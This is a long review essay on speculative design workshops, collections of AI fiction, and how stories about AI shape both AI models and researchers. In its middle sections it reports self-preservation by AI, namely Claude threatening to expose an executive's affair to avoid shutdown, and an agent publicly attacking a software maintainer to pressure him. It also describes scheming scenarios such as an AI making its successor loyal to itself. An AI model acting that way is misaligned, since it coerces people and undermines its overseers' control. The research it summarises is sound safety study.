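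Ten people wrote ten stories across two workshops. The first workshop produced mostly watches, assistants and brain chips. The second produced a centaur, a vampire and a great Eye that understood every language, although nobody had asked for mythical beings. Participants evidently picked up ideas from each other as they moved between stories, so for counting themes, the study is closer to two independent observations than ten.

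Researchers also have to decide whether a story is about the future. *Exploring technologies through imaginary worlds* (2026), by Mehnert and four co-editors, describes a range of ways to read science fiction, from an exploration of what could happen to an exaggeration of a present grievance. The translating glasses are closer to the second. A company that took them as a forecast might promise to fix the problem by 2040, even though the participant was describing one she already has.

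### When the picture keeps changing

In September 2025, 31 visitors to a Japanese science museum worked in eight groups to imagine cities with digital signs. After each round of discussion, a facilitator summarized the group's ideas as instructions for an AI image generator, and the group discussed the resulting image in the next round. *Negotiating Future Visions with AI-Generated Images in Cooperative Design Workshops* (Kubota, Maruya and colleagues, 2026) traces which topics survived from one image to the next.

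In one group, several people independently suggested using signs in disasters, such as to direct evacuations or give news of missing people. The facilitator included this in the instructions, but the image mostly showed roads that doubled as signs, and the group went on to talk about lanes and traffic. One participant asked "Is the park somewhere else?" and did not speak again in the record. Nobody had rejected the disaster signs, but someone judging by the later discussion might conclude that the group cared more about traffic than about disasters.

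Images also helped people find out what they didn't want. Another group proposed putting displays on bridges, road surfaces and guardrails. When they saw these ideas combined in an image of one street, they found it artificial and tiring to look at, and one person thought it looked like a place with a lot of crime. Another decided that perhaps the city should have no signs and each person should see only the information they wanted. A poll that asked about each kind of display separately might have found support for all three without showing that the same people disliked them together.

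One participant asked, "So, are we supposed to imagine a future city in which signage ..." They were, which limits what the exercise can show. The researchers all worked on digital signs, and 87% of the participants said they were interested in science and technology. The workshop can therefore suggest what such people would want from digital signs, but not whether a city should install them. The groups also spent more time on what an image can show, such as the width of a pavement, than on sound, purposes or the power supply.

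The lead researcher had suspected this narrowing while running the sessions, and that suspicion could have biased the analysis, so Kubota and colleagues looked for cases that didn't fit. They found several concerns that returned in another form. For example, the disaster group's interest in information that changes with the situation became an idea for live traffic guidance.

### A novel and a deck of cards

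Some organizers use an existing story instead of writing one. In *Beyond ‘The Circle’* (2026), Krishna and Ianniello used Dave Eggers's 2013 novel about a technology company that wants everyone's life to be visible. Six volunteers, four of them from education, each spent about two hours on an online board. They chose a theme, such as surveillance or burnout, and a "lens" from literary theory for reading extracts. They then compared the novel's world with ours by listing the weight of the past, the push of the present and the pull of the future. Finally, they wrote a poem or very short story imagining a different future.

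The researchers coded the results into five themes, including a wish for technology that strengthens human relationships and a wish to keep part of life private. These are unsurprising responses to a novel that attacks surveillance. Krishna and Ianniello chose a dystopia because they expected optimistic stories to provoke less criticism, and four of the six participants picked the critical theory lens. Even people with no strong views on privacy might have written much the same. The two participants quoted in support of the themes mainly praise the exercise.

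Krishna and Ianniello call their study a proof of concept, and it does show that people without forecasting training can do this work unsupervised. To learn about the participants' values, they would need a comparison group, perhaps one that reads about a similar company whose openness exposes corruption.

In *Fostering Design-Policy Collaboration through Contestation*, Yu, Hoggenmueller and colleagues (2026) had 12 researchers who work on self-driving vehicles attack each other's proposals. Because all the participants were specialists, the results are not evidence about the public. Participants drew cards that gave them a type of vehicle and a relationship with it. One group drew "street-cleaning vehicle" and "family member", and invented a seven-year-old boy adopted by the vehicle. The group worried that a vehicle with a parent's authority and a machine's strength could hurt the boy in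 an argument.

The group then split into designers and policymakers. The policymakers proposed subsidies for manufacturers whose vehicles had few conflicts with people. The designers complied, but added a button that let people switch off the recording used to detect conflicts. The policymakers then required every vehicle to have a government-developed conflict detector, which raised the problem of state surveillance. Yu and colleagues conclude that each fix moved the harm somewhere else. Unlike a list of concerns, the same exercise with members of the public might show which of these harms they would rather live with.

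The relationships on the cards came from a review of self-driving vehicles in films, so even the specialists taking part were partly working with screenwriters' ideas of what a car might be to its owner.

### More than a hundred people writing alone

A much larger study used no group discussion. For *Anticipating Impacts*, Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023) paid 156 residents of European Union countries to write short stories online about how AI that generates text or images could harm the news five years later. A third of the writers took part as ordinary news consumers, a third had worked in jobs such as journalism or marketing, and a third worked in information technology. The researchers removed 20 off-topic stories and 17 that a chatbot might have written, leaving 119. Two researchers coded the same 30 stories separately and merged their codes, and one of them then coded the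 rest.

Kieslich and colleagues found 50 kinds of harm, which they grouped into ten themes. News consumers wrote more about personal well-being, technology workers about security, and journalists and other content creators about the quality of the news. Some writers in Poland connected AI disinformation with Russia's war against Ukraine. Many characters in the stories responded by protesting or organizing together. The researchers found this interesting because the EU's AI Act focuses on individual rights and does much less to support collective action.

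People who write alone can't pick up ideas such as centaurs from each other, so each story is a separate observation. Having more writers also makes rare concerns more likely to appear. If one person in a hundred would raise a particular worry, a random sample of ten people has about a 10% chance of including someone who does, and a sample of 119 has about a 70% chance.

Finding a concern is much easier than measuring how common it is. If three people in a random group of ten raise a worry, the share of the public who would raise it could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. Even 119 stories give only rough estimates once they are divided into groups. Among the content creators, 29% thought that compulsory labels on AI-made news would do nothing to prevent the harm in their story, compared with 18% of the technology workers, but that difference comes from only four people.

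The participants weren't a random sample. About 70% had a degree and nearly 90% were white. Collecting more stories in the same way would not correct this, and Kieslich and colleagues recommend making a particular effort to include people such studies usually miss.

Omissions can also be informative. None of the 119 stories mentioned AI's environmental harms. If even one in 40 such writers would have brought these up, there would be only about a 5% chance of finding none, so the subject clearly wasn't on their minds. But the task was about news, and people who didn't think of electricity use while writing about journalists might still care about it a great deal. Kieslich and colleagues treat the omission as a reason to use experts' lists of risks as well.

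The instructions had asked only for harms, so the stories couldn't show whether people expected AI to do more harm than good. In *My Future with My Chatbot*, Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos (2024) let 106 Americans write about either good or bad effects of personal chatbots, then asked them why those effects mattered to them and how they related to their values. These questions are an improvement because the writer is the best person to say whether a story about a chatbot that reveals a secret is about privacy or loyalty, or whether the secret was just there for the plot.

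The same three researchers have since turned the approach into a general method for assessing AI's risks, with a guidebook for officials, in *Scenario-based sociotechnical envisioning (SSE)* (Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos, 2026). The newer *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) uses a language model to write a story about harm to the news, then rewrite it as if a new law were in force, such as one requiring publishers to provide tools for identifying AI-written articles. Comparing the two versions may help officials think of ways a law could fail, but it is not evidence of what citizens value, because no citizen wrote either version.

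### Objections and replies

The most serious objection to using these workshops as evidence of public values is that the scenarios reflect the organizers' choices. At a workshop on AI futures held by SCRIPTS, a research centre in Berlin, each group was assigned a dystopian, utopian or ambivalent scenario to write. The mix of hope and fear was therefore evidence only about the organizers' plan, though it would have been some evidence about the participants if the groups had been free to choose. A facilitator there was also sceptical about the utopias, because positive visions at earlier workshops had often been clichés about flying cars and household robots.

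Workshop materials can still influence participants who work one at a time. In *Imagining Design Workflows in Agentic AI Futures* (2025), professional designers and researchers worked individually with story cards about an imagined system called Idy. Individual sessions prevent a confident participant from leading the others. However, some cards asked what Idy could do to help and included suggested answers, which can lead every participant.

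Defenders can fairly reply that surveys steer people too, as the Moral Machine did, and that a recording at least lets others see the steering. Kubota and colleagues had kept the audio, instructions and images, so they could find the point where the disaster signs dropped out. Varying the material is a better remedy. The two images of Manchester let people say which objections depended on who ran the transport. A third image, with pedestrians and sunshine, would have shown how much of the gloom came from the empty streets.

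Another defence is that fiction brings out things ordinary interviews miss. *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot* (2025), a study of imagined AI copies of managers, makes this claim about power and relationships at work. This is plausible because criticizing an invented boss is safer than criticizing a real one. Researchers could test it by interviewing similar people without the fiction, much as the healthcare AI study described earlier compared answers with and without a story.

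Another objection to speculative design, which came out of art colleges and museums, is that designers project their own class and culture onto everyone's future. Basoah and colleagues cite research by Christina Harrington and others, who criticized participatory design for using craft supplies, jargon and childish activities that suit privileged participants better than Black communities. In response, Basoah's team let participants write the futures themselves. Basoah, who is a Black American, ran both sessions alone, and the team invited participants to comment on its analysis.

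That deals with part of the objection, but eight of the ten participants had a bachelor's degree, none was over 34, and the team recruited partly through the lead researcher's online network. Researchers who share their participants' race can still hear mostly from people of their own class. Basoah and colleagues say older people might have brought different memories of technology and more scepticism.

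The methods are also loosely defined. "Design fiction" can refer to computer-drawn streets, a relay of sticky notes or a story about a boy and his street cleaner, so an official can learn little about the others from success with one. Yu and colleagues cite a related criticism, that many such exercises provoke people without producing reasoning that policymakers can use. Researchers can help by publishing their materials, as Yu and colleagues did with their cards and Basoah and colleagues did with their script. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) systematically reviews how computing researchers use scenarios.

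Shared materials let researchers repeat a workshop with different people, but repeating the analysis requires a second team to code the same transcripts without seeing the first team's themes. If both teams found that people minded the fridge less when the state ran it, an official could rely on that finding more than on enthusiastic accounts of a rich discussion.

### Art installations and staged futures

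Much speculative design never reaches a workshop. Voss and colleagues observe that most of it appears in galleries, away from the wider public it seeks to engage. Dunne and Raby's *United Micro Kingdoms*, commissioned by London's Design Museum in 2013, imagined a UK with competing political and economic systems. Its images were rough and almost cartoon-like, so visitors could see at once that they weren't meant to be real. This avoids the problem Voss and colleagues had with the dry weather in Manchester. *75 Watt*, from the same year, used a film and a physical object to explore factory labour. Revell's 2014 film *The Monopoly of Legitimate Use* explored how technology affects what it means to be a state.

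Artists have no duty to measure how their work affects people. But when a museum or funder claims that an exhibition changed how the public thinks about AI, visitor numbers and good reviews can't support that claim.

In 2006 Stuart Candy and Jake Dunagan staged four scenes about Hawaii in 2050 for 600 people, in a project commissioned by the state legislature. The audience played citizens at a debate between candidates for governor, a citizenship ceremony for climate refugees, an environmental workshop and a business pitch. In a survey afterwards, 92% agreed that the experience "was thought-provoking and motivates me to action".

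That figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The statement combines two claims, so people who had enjoyed the day but planned to do nothing had no accurate answer. Guests also tend to be polite about an event staged for them. The survey recorded an intention, and checking whether anyone acted on it would have required contacting people again months later.

A museum could do better without spending much. It could stage the mock benefits office, where an AI caseworker hands each visitor a printed refusal, and on alternate days include the offer of an appeal to a human in the letter. A month later, staff could ask the same questions about machines that decide claims of all the visitors and of people who had booked tickets but not yet come. Comparing the answers of visitors from the two kinds of day would show whether the right of appeal changes what people will accept. Comparing visitors with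 the people still waiting would show whether the installation had affected anyone's views.

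## What collections of AI stories contain, and what AI models learn from them

Unlike workshop participants, novelists, cartoonists and film-makers have been imagining intelligent machines for more than a century without being asked. Researchers can collect their work to get the large samples needed for claims about a culture, then label and count what the stories contain. Companies also train language models on text that includes fiction about AI, so these stories may affect how real AI systems behave.

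### Eight hopes and fears

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, of the University of Cambridge, surveyed 300 works of fiction and nonfiction for *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019). They sorted what people imagine about AI into four hopes, each paired with a fear:

| Hope | Fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: much longer lives | Inhumanity: losing one's identity |
| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: becoming redundant |
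| Gratification: AI that fulfils one's desires | Alienation: people becoming redundant to each other |
| Dominance: power over others | Uprising: AI turning against us |

Cave and Dihal link each hope to the corresponding fear through the idea of control. In Jack Williamson's 1947 story "With Folded Hands," for example, robots take over every chore and dangerous task. This sounds like ease, but the robots won't stop when people ask, so people end up with nothing to do.

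The list is useful because arguments about AI fiction are mostly about uprising, which is only one of the eight themes. Including nonfiction also helped, since a thriller needs a threat but a futurist's essay doesn't. However, the list doesn't show how common each theme is, and another pair of readers might have divided the same works differently.

### 115 machines, mostly from Japan and America

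*Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction* (Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues, 2022) studied 115 individual fictional AIs from works published between 1912 and 2019. Six critics and one writer, all members of Japan's association of science fiction writers, helped the researchers choose them. Of the works, 55 came from Japan and 52 from the United States. Most were novels, and only seven were films.

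Two experts scored each AI on a five-step scale for qualities such as friendliness, consciousness, language ability and human shape. Their scores agreed well (0.86 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The researchers then used cluster analysis, which groups items with similar scores, and found four types:

| Type | Number | Typical job | Example | Friendliness (0 to 1) |
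|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 46 | Housework | Atom in *Astro Boy* | 0.84 |
| Buddy | 26 | Military work, often as a vehicle | HAL 9000 in *2001* | 0.56 |
| Infrastructure | 25 | Running facilities | Skynet in *The Terminator* | 0.82 |
| Machine | 18 | One fixed task | Robot Mother in "The Mechanical Mice" | 0.58 |

Human-like AIs were the most common type, at 40%. The infrastructure type is the newest. The earliest example is in Shinichi Hoshi's *Voice Net* (1970), in which an AI spread across the telephone system recommends things to people and rates them, rather as the internet does now. By my count from their table, human-like AIs fell from 45% of those created before 1996 to 24% of those created since, while infrastructure rose from 16% to 38%. (The totals for each period in their text don't match those in their table, so the size of the shift is uncertain.)

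The typical AI in this collection is surprisingly friendly to humans, with an average friendliness score of about 0.73 across all 115 AIs. Yet the experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said the dominant stories are about humanoid robots that serve us or try to exterminate us. They mentioned *The Terminator* most often, followed by HAL. One called this "a very common and very problematic narrative".

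Both results can be right. Osawa and colleagues wanted variety, so when several AIs were alike, they kept only the original. A hundred imitations of Skynet would count as one. Their collection covers the range of machines that writers have invented, but it can't show how often each kind appears. The interviewees described the stories people remember, which a few very successful films dominate. The collection is therefore better evidence of what writers can imagine, and the interviews are better evidence of what the public has in mind.

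People often say that Japanese stories treat robots as friends and Western ones treat them as threats. Osawa and colleagues recorded country and friendliness, so their data could help test this, but their analysis groups the AIs by type instead of country. They also warn that their choices may reflect a Japanese background. Their collection contains only eight works from anywhere other than Japan and the United States, including two published worldwide, so it provides almost no evidence about stories from India, Nigeria or Brazil.

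In *Estranged Predictions* (2025), researchers hid the words for humans, animals and machines in sentences from science fiction and asked a language model called RoBERTa to fill the gaps. One sentence was H. G. Wells's comparison of the Martians' vehicles to "human machines", with "human" removed. Where a word for a machine was missing, the model's guesses for science fiction included deities, spirits, demons, angels and aliens, a wider range than for general fiction. Where a word for a human was missing, its guesses were seldom mechanical. This suggests that science fiction writers have a fairly stable idea of the human and a loose idea of the machine. But RoBERTa was trained on other texts, so its guesses reflect those as well as the stories.

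### White machines and their authors

In *The Whiteness of AI* (2020), Cave and Dihal argue that people mostly portray AI as white, in colour, ethnicity or both. They find this in humanoid robots, chatbots and virtual assistants, stock images, and film and television. One explanation they consider is that the makers mostly work in white surroundings and depict what they know. Another is that Western culture has long associated intelligence and power with white people, so its makers imagine intelligent, powerful machines as white. In the University of Cambridge's account of the paper, Dihal adds that if people think AI is less fallible than humans and also picture it as white, its decisions could be dangerous for people who aren't white.

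The two explanations predict different things. If surroundings are the full explanation, writers and designers who aren't white should mostly create machines that look like themselves. If the association with intelligence also matters, some of them should still make their cleverest machines white, but do so less often for robot servants and labourers. Counting characters by race and role could help to separate the two. Osawa and colleagues' data can't be used for this because the researchers recorded human shape but not race or sex.

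The philosopher Shelley Park criticized the paper, and Cave and Dihal replied in *Race and AI*, which explains how portrayals of AI can vary a great deal without being diverse. White characters, and machines that look white, can be heroes, villains, servants or gods, while people of colour get a narrower set of stereotyped roles. A study that only counted kinds of role could therefore find plenty of variety and miss this disparity.

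There is less evidence about sex. In the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, the researcher Beth Singler says that most AI stories are written "for and by young, white men". This is an expert's impression, which researchers could check by counting authors. Artificial women in fiction are often things men make for themselves, such as the statue that Pygmalion marries and the heroine of Amy Thomson's *Virtual Girl*, a novel that criticizes the pattern.

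### A robot cat's pocket

A long series from a single culture can show what its author thought readers would wish for. In Fujiko F. Fujio's Japanese comic *Doraemon*, a robot cat from the 22nd century pulls gadgets from his pocket to help a schoolboy named Nobita, often with unintended and funny results. *Doraemon's Gadget Lab* (Tran, 2025) sorts 379 of these gadgets into 10 groups and 33 subgroups according to the needs they meet.

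The groups include gadgets for controlling time and space, automating tasks, and influencing how other people behave. The Go-Home Music Box, for example, plays a tune that forces anyone who hears it to go home. Tran concludes that human needs stay the same over time, but the ways of meeting them change. Doraemon's gadgets are mostly physical objects with one obvious purpose, and many of their effects can be undone, whereas modern devices rely on software and do many things at once.

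The gadgets in *Doraemon* are good evidence of what amuses its readers but weaker evidence of what people need, because Nobita is a child and a comedy needs gadgets that could go wrong. The gadgets' effects may be reversible for a similar reason. Because the episodes are separate, each has to end with things back to normal. The comic would therefore need reversible gadgets whether or not people want reversible technology, so the gadgets are little evidence that people want it (the likelihood ratio is close to 1).

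Tran also looked for a modern counterpart to each kind of gadget, using chatbots, Google and fan discussions. Some matches are striking, such as a box in a 1979 chapter that studies an artist's style and produces a new comic in it, as AI image generators now do. But someone who searches for a resemblance will usually find one, and other gadgets are far beyond current technology, such as a door that opens anywhere within 100,000 light years. The collection is more useful as a source of ideas than as a set of predictions. For example, it could help a designer who had never considered giving each function its own object.

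### How SciFi-Benchmark works

*SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind and Princeton University, used fiction to test whether a robot controlled by a modern language model would make better decisions than the robots in stories.

The researchers first asked a language model to list works in which a robot or an AI makes an ethical or unethical decision. This gave 824 titles, including 95 scientific books such as Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. For each title, the model listed the moments of decision, described the situation, recorded what the machine did, and invented other good and bad things it could have done. In *WALL-E*, for example, a rubbish-collecting robot on a ruined Earth finds a green sprout growing in a boot. It could look after the sprout, ignore it, crush it and keep the boot, or take the boot apart to see how the sprout grew. The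 process produced 9,056 questions and 53,384 answers.

The model worked from memory, without the books or scripts, so it made mistakes. In its version of *The Terminator*, Skynet attacks to protect the planet instead of itself. The researchers argue that this doesn't matter for testing ethical judgement, because an altered dilemma is still a dilemma. That is fair for a test, but the mistakes make the dataset unreliable as a record of what the stories contain.

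The model then wrote rules that would prevent the bad decisions and allow the good ones. The researchers combined these rules into "constitutions", lists of principles for a model to follow. They tried choosing rules at random, and also had the model add them one at a time, rejecting any that were unethical or overlapped with a more important rule. They also asked the model to find problems with a rule and rewrite it. One rule based on Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* allowed a robot to use violence against humans in immediate self-defence. The model flagged that a robot could exploit this, and the amended rule forbids self-defence that could harm a human.

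For the comparison with people, the researchers used 51 questions with 264 answers, drawn from six works. Three people marked each answer as desirable, undesirable or neutral. The main results cover only the 189 answers on which all three agreed:

| What the researchers compared with the human judgements | Agreement |
|---|---|
| What the machines in the stories did | 21.2% |
| Random answers | 52.4% |
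| Gemini 1.5 Pro with no constitution | 79.4% |
| Gemini with Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics | 91.0% |
| Gemini with the Three Laws after one round of amendment | 95.8% |

When the researchers told Gemini to reverse its understanding of good and bad, its agreement fell to 23.3% without a constitution but stayed at 92.3% with a constitution of 128 rules, each amended up to ten times. That constitution, however, was about 309,000 characters long. A long list of specific rules leaves a corrupted model less room for interpretation.

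Gemini's lead over the fictional machines is less impressive than it looks, because the machines had to act while Gemini judged written answers. Storytellers also need their machines to make dramatic mistakes, so the machines were almost certain to score low. Some of the improvement from a constitution may come from an easier question, because Gemini then had to say whether an answer broke a rule instead of whether it was desirable. Excluding answers on which the raters disagreed also removed the hardest cases. Constitutions derived from the stories did well on a separate benchmark built mostly from real images and hospital injury reports, which is better evidence that some of the rules are useful outside fiction.

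The researchers also had a model label the reasons for bad decisions in 13,058 moments from 783 works. The most common were misinterpreting orders (14.8%), sacrificing some people for a greater good (14.6%) and conflicting goals (11.9%). Self-preservation accounted for 5.1%, and seeking a strategic advantage for 0.3%. This is another sign that deliberate uprisings are less typical of AI fiction than their fame suggests, although both the labels and the recalled story details came from a model.

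The researchers conclude that generally capable AI will tend to have common sense, because Gemini understands what people want much better than fictional machines do. They therefore think the paperclip maximizer is unlikely. But Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on a machine misunderstanding people. An AI could know that its makers would object to being turned into paperclips and do it anyway, if it cared more about paperclips. To test for this, researchers need to look at what a model does when it has something to gain from behaving badly.

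### Training models on stories about AI

AI companies have run such tests. In a well-known one from 2025, Anthropic gave its model Claude control of an email account at an invented company. The emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut Claude down. Claude often threatened to expose the affair. One model noted in its reasoning that this "could be considered blackmail" and did it anyway.

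One suspected cause is the text that models learn from. Developers first train a model to predict enormous amounts of text (pretraining), then teach it to behave as a helpful assistant (post-training). If most of the AIs in the pretraining text are treacherous, the model may learn that AIs behave treacherously. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training small models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (words and pieces of words), varying only what the text said about AI.

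The researchers trained one model on ordinary web text and another on web text with most discussion of AI filtered out, including fictional villains such as HAL. They trained other models on the ordinary text plus about 1% invented documents, in which AIs behaved badly for some models and well for others. The invented documents included research papers, news articles, textbook chapters, science fiction passages and plot summaries.

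The researchers then asked each model what it would do as an AI in thousands of situations, with one good option and one bad but tempting one. Another AI model, Claude Opus 4.5, had written the questions from texts about AI safety. One came from a passage of *AI 2027* in which an AI called Agent-4 plans to make its successor loyal to itself. The figures below are the percentages of bad choices:

| Text about AI in training | Questions that matched the invented documents | Questions with no matching documents | Matching questions after post-training |
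|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Bad AIs added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Bad AIs added only in a short final stage | 74% | 68% | 43% |
| Good AIs added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |

(For the last column, the researchers also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless.)

The good examples had by far the largest effect, and it persisted through post-training. The bad examples had a less consistent effect. Adding them throughout raised the rate only from 45% to 51%, and after post-training that model behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. Adding the bad examples at the end did more damage, which lasted.

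This is strong evidence that what a model reads about AI affects what it says an AI would do. It is weaker evidence about fiction in particular, because the filter also removed news and safety research, and the invented documents were of many kinds. Tice and colleagues also tested ordinary stories with well-behaved AIs, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, but these worked much less well than the targeted documents. One possible reason is that most of a story is about other characters, scenery and plot. Another is that the targeted documents closely resembled the test questions.

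The models were also far smaller than today's leading ones, and choosing between two written options is easier than resisting temptation over a long task. Training each model took about 20,000 hours on a specialized chip, so the researchers couldn't repeat the runs to measure how much the results vary by chance.

### Anthropic's well-behaved characters

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) worked with Anthropic's much larger models. They suspected that Claude had treated the blackmail test as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as an AI in such a story would. Its safety training had consisted mostly of conversations, which gave it little other guidance for acting alone. In a related test, the model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which suggests that its good behaviour was partly tied to the name Claude.

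To counter this, they used an AI model to write clearly fictional stories in which an AI follows Claude's constitution, Anthropic's account of the character and values it wants Claude to have. Although the stories weren't about blackmail, training on 14 million tokens of them significantly reduced bad behaviour in the tests. In a larger experiment, a mixture of documents about the constitution and stories about good AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

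Kutasov and colleagues also measured the effect of adding around 12,000 stories to the documents. The stories narrated the character's thoughts as it set boundaries or stayed calm, often in ordinary but difficult conversations. Bad behaviour was 1.3 to 3 times less common with the stories than with the documents alone. The researchers don't know whether the psychological detail mattered or whether any stories about kind AIs would have worked.

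Training Claude on conversations in which it gave users thoughtful advice about ethical dilemmas was more efficient than training it on fiction. Just 3 million tokens of these conversations reduced bad behaviour to about 1% on average across three tests. In related work that Anthropic published on open models, documents explaining a model's principles worked well only when combined with examples of good conversations. Together they cut bad behaviour from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another.

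The Next Web's headline *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) goes further than the research. Kutasov and colleagues say that Claude "most likely" learned its expectations from science fiction, but they didn't train a version without science fiction to check. The success of the good stories is only weak evidence that evil-AI stories caused the blackmail. If they did, there might be a 90% chance that good stories would reduce it. If the cause was something else, such as real cases of human blackmail in the training text, the chance might still be 70%, which gives a likelihood ratio of only about 1.3.

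A model might also blackmail an invented executive because the test reads like fiction, and behave better in a real office. Anthropic (2026) describes a case outside the laboratory that makes this less reassuring. A volunteer who maintains widely used software rejected an AI agent's contribution, and the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind.

### Stories that could make themselves true

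The disaster films Kirby discusses could prevent what they predicted by frightening people into action. A story about a treacherous AI could also frighten its human readers into action, but an AI trained on it could learn to be treacherous. Tice and colleagues call this second effect self-fulfilling misalignment. Nobody has measured both effects for the same story, but their results give a rough idea of the size of the second.

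Tice and colleagues added 5 billion tokens of bad examples during the main stage of pretraining, which raised the rate of bad choices by only six points before post-training. A 100,000-word novel is about 130,000 tokens, so they added the equivalent of about 38,000 novels. One new novel about a rogue AI would therefore make almost no difference. A famous story could have more influence because thousands of people summarize, review and argue about it, and all that text may end up in the training data too. Timing also matters, since a tenth as many tokens of bad examples did much more damage in the final stage.

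This is a poor argument for asking writers to stop warning about AI. Removing nearly all discussion of AI from the training data helped much less than adding examples of AI behaving well, and no group of writers could achieve such a removal. Developers can add those examples themselves, though this lowers scores on tests of general ability by a few points. In many of the examples in Tice and colleagues' experiment, the AI considered the harmful option and explained why it refused. Writers who want to help could have their AI characters do the same, and the temptation would still give the story a plot.

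Because stories may influence AI models, predictions about AI are also harder to score. Suppose an AI in 2028 secretly designs its successor to be loyal to itself, as in *AI 2027*. The forecasters might have reasoned well about such an AI's goals, or the AI might have learned the behavior from their story. If the second explanation is plausible, the match is weaker evidence of their foresight.

AI developers can test what a story changed by training a model without it, whereas historians usually can't rerun events without a story. Developers could train two copies of a model, remove *AI 2027* and everything written about it from one copy's training text, and give both the same opportunity to betray their developers. If both did so equally often, the story probably wasn't the cause. Tice and colleagues have published their models, so researchers can already make a cruder comparison between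 a model trained on ordinary text about AI and one trained on very little text about AI.

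## How fiction has influenced AI researchers and inventors

Researchers can't test what an engineer who read Asimov at twelve would have built without him, the way developers can test a text's influence on an AI model by retraining the model without it. Researchers instead rely on engineers' memories, papers and patents, and on how people behave just after watching science fiction.

### Twenty AI researchers and their books

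Sarah Dillon, who developed storylistening with Claire Craig, and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard interviewed twenty practising AI researchers in the UK about what they read for pleasure. In *What AI researchers read*, they combine the interviews with earlier evidence and identify six areas in which literature plays a part. Dillon (2022), in *Tell me what you read (or watch)*, gives examples of each:

| Area | Example |
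|---|---|
| Research focus | William Gibson's *Neuromancer* made a team working on network technology think about a cooler interface |
| Career choice | Asimov's robot stories made one reader want to be the real Susan Calvin, their robot expert |
| Community | A major AI research centre named two communal areas after Asimov and Iain M. Banks |
| Communication | Researchers use *The Terminator* to explain how their own work differs from it |
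| Ethics | *Madame Bovary* helped one researcher to develop an ethical self-consciousness |
| Possible societies | The Bloomsbury group's life and writing offered a model of a future without work |

Only the first area concerns what researchers build, and the influence there was slight. The network researcher said that his team hadn't got its research ideas from *Neuromancer*. Another researcher, who works on computing and emotion, credited Agatha Christie with improving her understanding of human behaviour. A survey limited to science fiction would have missed Christie and Flaubert.

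A sample of twenty people can show that reading matters in these ways to some researchers, but not how often it does. Dillon wants larger studies to test the six categories. She is also wary of the famous cases. Arthur C. Clarke, for example, proposed the communications satellite in a 1945 letter to the magazine *Wireless World*, not in a story, as people often say. Clarke's fictional space elevator did inspire the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky to spend six months with scientists at a US national laboratory, trying unsuccessfully to design a pulley that could haul things into space.

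Shared reading can also keep people out. Most of the works that interviewees mentioned seem to be by white Anglo-American men. One researcher took the names of those communal areas as a signal that she ought to read Asimov and Banks, and a newcomer who hadn't read them might have felt out of place.

### Does science fiction recruit scientists?

*Evidencing the Interaction Between Science Fiction Enthusiasm and Career Aspirations* (Stanway, 2022) reports a survey of astronomers at the UK's National Astronomy Meeting, where people placed stickers on a poster chart. One axis ran from loathing science fiction to loving it, and the other from "indifferent" to "influenced". Of 239 stickers, 93% indicated an interest in science fiction and 69% that it had influenced the person's career or life choices.

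The poster was about science fiction, so fans were more likely to stop at it. But even if nobody else among the 643 in-person attendees felt any influence, the share would still be about a quarter, assuming each sticker came from a different astronomer. The harder problems are that the question covered "life choices" as well as careers, and that there was no comparison group, such as accountants.

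An interest in science can also lead people to science fiction. In Stanway's earlier survey of 36 people in her department, several said they had become interested in science first and that science fiction appealed to the same sense of wonder. Some said real events, such as the Moon landings, had mattered more. Stanway also cites Orthia's survey of 575 people interested in both science and *Doctor Who*. At least three-quarters of those who answered said the programme had made no difference to their education or career.

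### Counting mentions in research papers

Published papers offer evidence of fiction's influence that doesn't depend on anyone's memory. *Exploring the Referral and Usage of Science-Fiction in HCI Literature* (Jordan, Mubin and colleagues, 2018) searched 5,812 papers from CHI, a leading conference on how people use computers. Only 83 contained "science fiction" or a variant of it, and 31 of those mentioned it only trivially, for example as a genre in a film recommender. The remaining 52 were fewer than one in a hundred of the papers searched, and ten of them were about robots or AI.

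Even a meaningful mention isn't necessarily a sign of influence. One of the 52 papers includes Skynet because spectators at a Go match between a human and a machine mentioned Skynet when asked about AI. The search would also have missed any paper that discussed *The Terminator* without calling it science fiction. Jordan and colleagues suspect that explicit mentions reflect only a fraction of the real influence, which is plausible because scientists seldom explain in a paper what first made them curious.

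Jordan (2019), in *A Meta-Study and Content Analysis of Science Fiction in Computer Science Research*, examined a random sample of 500 from 1,647 engineering and computing publications that mention science fiction. The references appeared mainly in opinion pieces, where they usually served as inspiration, and were more often to films than to books. The same few Western works, such as *Star Trek* and *2001*, came up repeatedly. If science fiction regularly supplied technical ideas, more of the references should have appeared in papers that describe a new device or method.

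### Looking for stories in patents

Hugo Gernsback thought science fiction supplied technical ideas. In 1926 he founded *Amazing Stories*, the first magazine devoted to the genre, and he held dozens of patents, many for radio and telephone parts. He compared a story to a patent because the author describes a device and a reader can then work out how to make it. In 1952 he proposed that authors should get provisional patents on inventions that nobody could build yet.

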